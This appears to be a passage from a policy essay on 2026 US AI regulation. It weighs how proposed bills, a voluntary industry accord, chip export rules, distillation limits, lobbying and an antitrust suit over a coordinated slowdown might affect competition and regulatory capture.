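*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would give a new regulator in the Commerce Department the power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and hold developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to others. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. None of the bills has become law, and only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer.

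The strictest bill, SAFE, may not be the most expensive for newcomers, because the government does the testing. MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on independent organizations, which would probably charge developers. A $5 million test would be trivial for OpenAI but would take a tenth of the revenue of a lab that brings in $50 million. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), discussing a different proposal, also suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private testing industry, since there are only about five frontier labs.

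The institute warns that an approval requirement works only as well as the agency's staffing allows. Suppose five labs each release a model every eight weeks, or about 33 a year altogether, and the agency can test only 25. The backlog would grow by about eight models a year. The agency might then fast-track updates from developers it already knows, which would be sensible but would make newcomers wait longest.

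Liability favors small developers unless the law also makes them buy insurance, which they may not be able to afford. A company with $50 million can lose at most $50 million to a $1 billion claim, while Google could have to pay the full amount.

SAFE would also let the government limit how fast models improve or how much computing goes into developing them. A limit on each company's rate of improvement would protect the leader's position. Suppose the leader's model scores 100 on some measure of ability, a newcomer's scores 50, and a rule lets each improve by 20 percent a year. After a year they score 120 and 60, and the newcomer can't catch up while the rule lasts. A cap of 120 for every model would hold the leader to the same score that year but let the newcomer close the gap.

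A weaker federal law could start from terms the largest companies have already accepted. In late September Trump signed a voluntary accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that it commits the companies to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to review both, and that it may "make sense to codify these steps" over time. The companies have until December 31 to hire the auditors, but the auditors have no deadline to finish, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

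If Congress turned the accord into law without a size threshold, the six companies would pay almost nothing extra, but a lab with 40 employees would need its own safety monitoring team, auditor and independent board committee before it could launch.

### Trade barriers against Chinese developers

US limits on Chinese developers deliberately hold back competitors. The stated reason is national security, but the limits can also raise American developers' margins.

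The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and Chinese developers got around this partly by renting chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it completely loses access to rented chips abroad, according to unnamed sources in *The Business Times*'s *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

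Slower releases would weaken open models as competitors even if each new one still came close to the frontier. If an open model is three months behind at release, the gap averages six months when the next one comes six months later, and nine months when it takes a year. Releases by other Chinese developers, Amazon and Meta would partly offset the longer wait. American AI companies may also gain because Chinese companies no longer bid against them for the same chips. Nvidia loses sales, however, so American companies have conflicting interests in the rule.

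Limits on distillation could raise Chinese developers' costs too. A competitor might spend $250,000 on tokens to get a million answers from a model, but it would spend $50 million if it had to pay people $50 per answer to write them. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Trump's June order makes it policy to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries.

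An effective ban on distillation could also help customers, because leading developers would have less reason to delay access to their best models. But a broad ban from Congress would stop American startups from distilling the leaders' models too.

China may also restrict the supply of AI technology. In October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, though open-source exports would be easier to license, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

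### Is Anthropic trying to capture its regulators?

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic on X of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he said was damaging startups. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had just published an essay about his fear of increasingly powerful AI.

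Amodei replied a week later that SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed, exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue from its main requirements. He added that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense.

Amodei's first point is convincing. SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on Anthropic and almost none on startups, which is the opposite of what a company would want from a barrier to entry. His second point is weaker, because most of the startups that buy Claude are not the ones that might replace it. A company can want thousands of app developers as customers and still prefer not to compete with a new frontier lab.

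In 2023, the AI researcher Andrew Ng told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were stirring up fear of human extinction because they didn't want to compete with open-source AI. OpenAI was openly advocating licenses for powerful models at the time, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Ng's accusation fits licensing much better than Sacks's fits SB 53. But OpenAI didn't get a licensing law, and by 2025 it was asking the federal government to shield developers from state rules.

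Anthropic's policy requests are mixed evidence on whether it wants rules that keep competitors out. In 2024 it asked California to weaken SB 1047, a stricter bill that the governor later vetoed, by removing a new state agency and penalties that applied before any harm had occurred. A company that wanted to burden its competitors would probably have kept both. But Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law. Anthropic would be bound by that process too, but could handle it more easily than a newcomer.

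The safety case for rules doesn't depend on Anthropic's motives. In September 2026 a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Public Citizen asked the Senate for mandatory standards and independent audits, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The coalition cited that summer's incidents involving AI agents and several whistleblowers, and insisted that the government, not the companies, should set the standards. Anthropic could still profit from these requirements, much as Yandle's bootleggers profited from Sunday closing laws, but the incidents would still have happened.

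### Who pays to influence the rules

Most of the industry's known campaign money has gone toward reducing regulation, at least at the state level. Leading the Future, a political group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, reported raising $125 million in 2025. It prefers a light national framework to state laws, and its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act. Meta reportedly set aside $65 million for state elections. Anthropic, however, gave $20 million in early 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

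The industry's groups outspent those favoring safety rules, but Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that the industry's groups did poorly in the November midterms and the safety groups did well. Hashim and colleagues expect AI spending in the 2028 election to be far larger.

Lobbying inside the government may matter more than elections. Trump had planned to sign a stronger version of his June order on May 21 but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Sacks had accused Anthropic of shaping regulation, and he seems to have influenced it in the other direction, toward a weaker order.

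Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about these kinds of influence for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to weak regulation, no regulation, or regulation that overemphasized some goals. Few of the tactics they described involved elections. Agenda-setting, which means influencing what officials regard as the problem, came up in 15 of the interviews, direct advocacy in 13, and influence over academic research in 10. For example, a company that funds much of the research on AI risk can affect which risks officials hear about without asking for a particular law.

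These are informed opinions, not measurements of influence, and Wei and colleagues collected them before any law in this section's table existed, except the EU's. But the spending since then fits the experts' main worry better than Sacks's.

### Safety talks or a cartel?

Antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, which is a problem for AI companies that want to slow down together for safety. Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that AI companies could discuss safety, while Altman said this work didn't have to wait for one. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had illegally agreed to slow AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

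The leading AI developers would have a financial motive to agree to slow down. If three of them each spend $50 billion a year on training and agree to halve that, they save a total of $75 billion a year, and their customers wait longer for better models. But open-weight developers outside the agreement would soon catch up and force prices down, so the leaders would find it hard to profit from a slowdown unless a law also bound everyone else.

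The plaintiffs have to prove an agreement, and similar public statements alone don't amount to one. Companies may also lobby together for a law that would slow everyone down, because American courts generally protect joint lobbying even when its purpose is to hurt competitors, a principle that comes partly from the *Pennington* case. So the law treats a private agreement to slow down more harshly than joint lobbying for a compulsory slowdown, although a compulsory slowdown could protect the leaders more.

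An antitrust waiver could be narrow enough to limit the danger, since companies can share safety test results or warn each other about an attack without revealing prices or release dates. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Such guidance might be enough for talks of this kind.

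### What has anyone measured?

None of these rules has a measured effect on how many companies enter the AI market. New York's and Illinois's laws aren't in force yet, and California's has applied for less than a year, during which Meta returned to the frontier and Amazon began releasing open models. The June export directive obviously affected sales, but those of an established company. The chip rules are the most likely to show a measurable effect first, but the longer wait between Moonshot's releases is only a forecast.

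The evidence of capture is just as weak. The best candidate is the change to the RAISE Act, because the fines fell by 90 percent after the industry had opposed the original bill. To prove capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard, a critic would have to show that the public interest required the higher fines and that lobbying brought them down. Matching California's law is also a reasonable aim. Even if the industry did win the change, the weaker law spares small companies and so does not create a barrier against them.

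Researchers could look for developers that stay just below 10^26 operations or $500 million in revenue, or for models released later in Europe than in the United States. But there are only about five frontier labs, so statistics won't show much. If Congress passes an approval requirement, the regulator's records would be more useful, and the law could require the regulator to publish how long new and established developers each wait for a decision.
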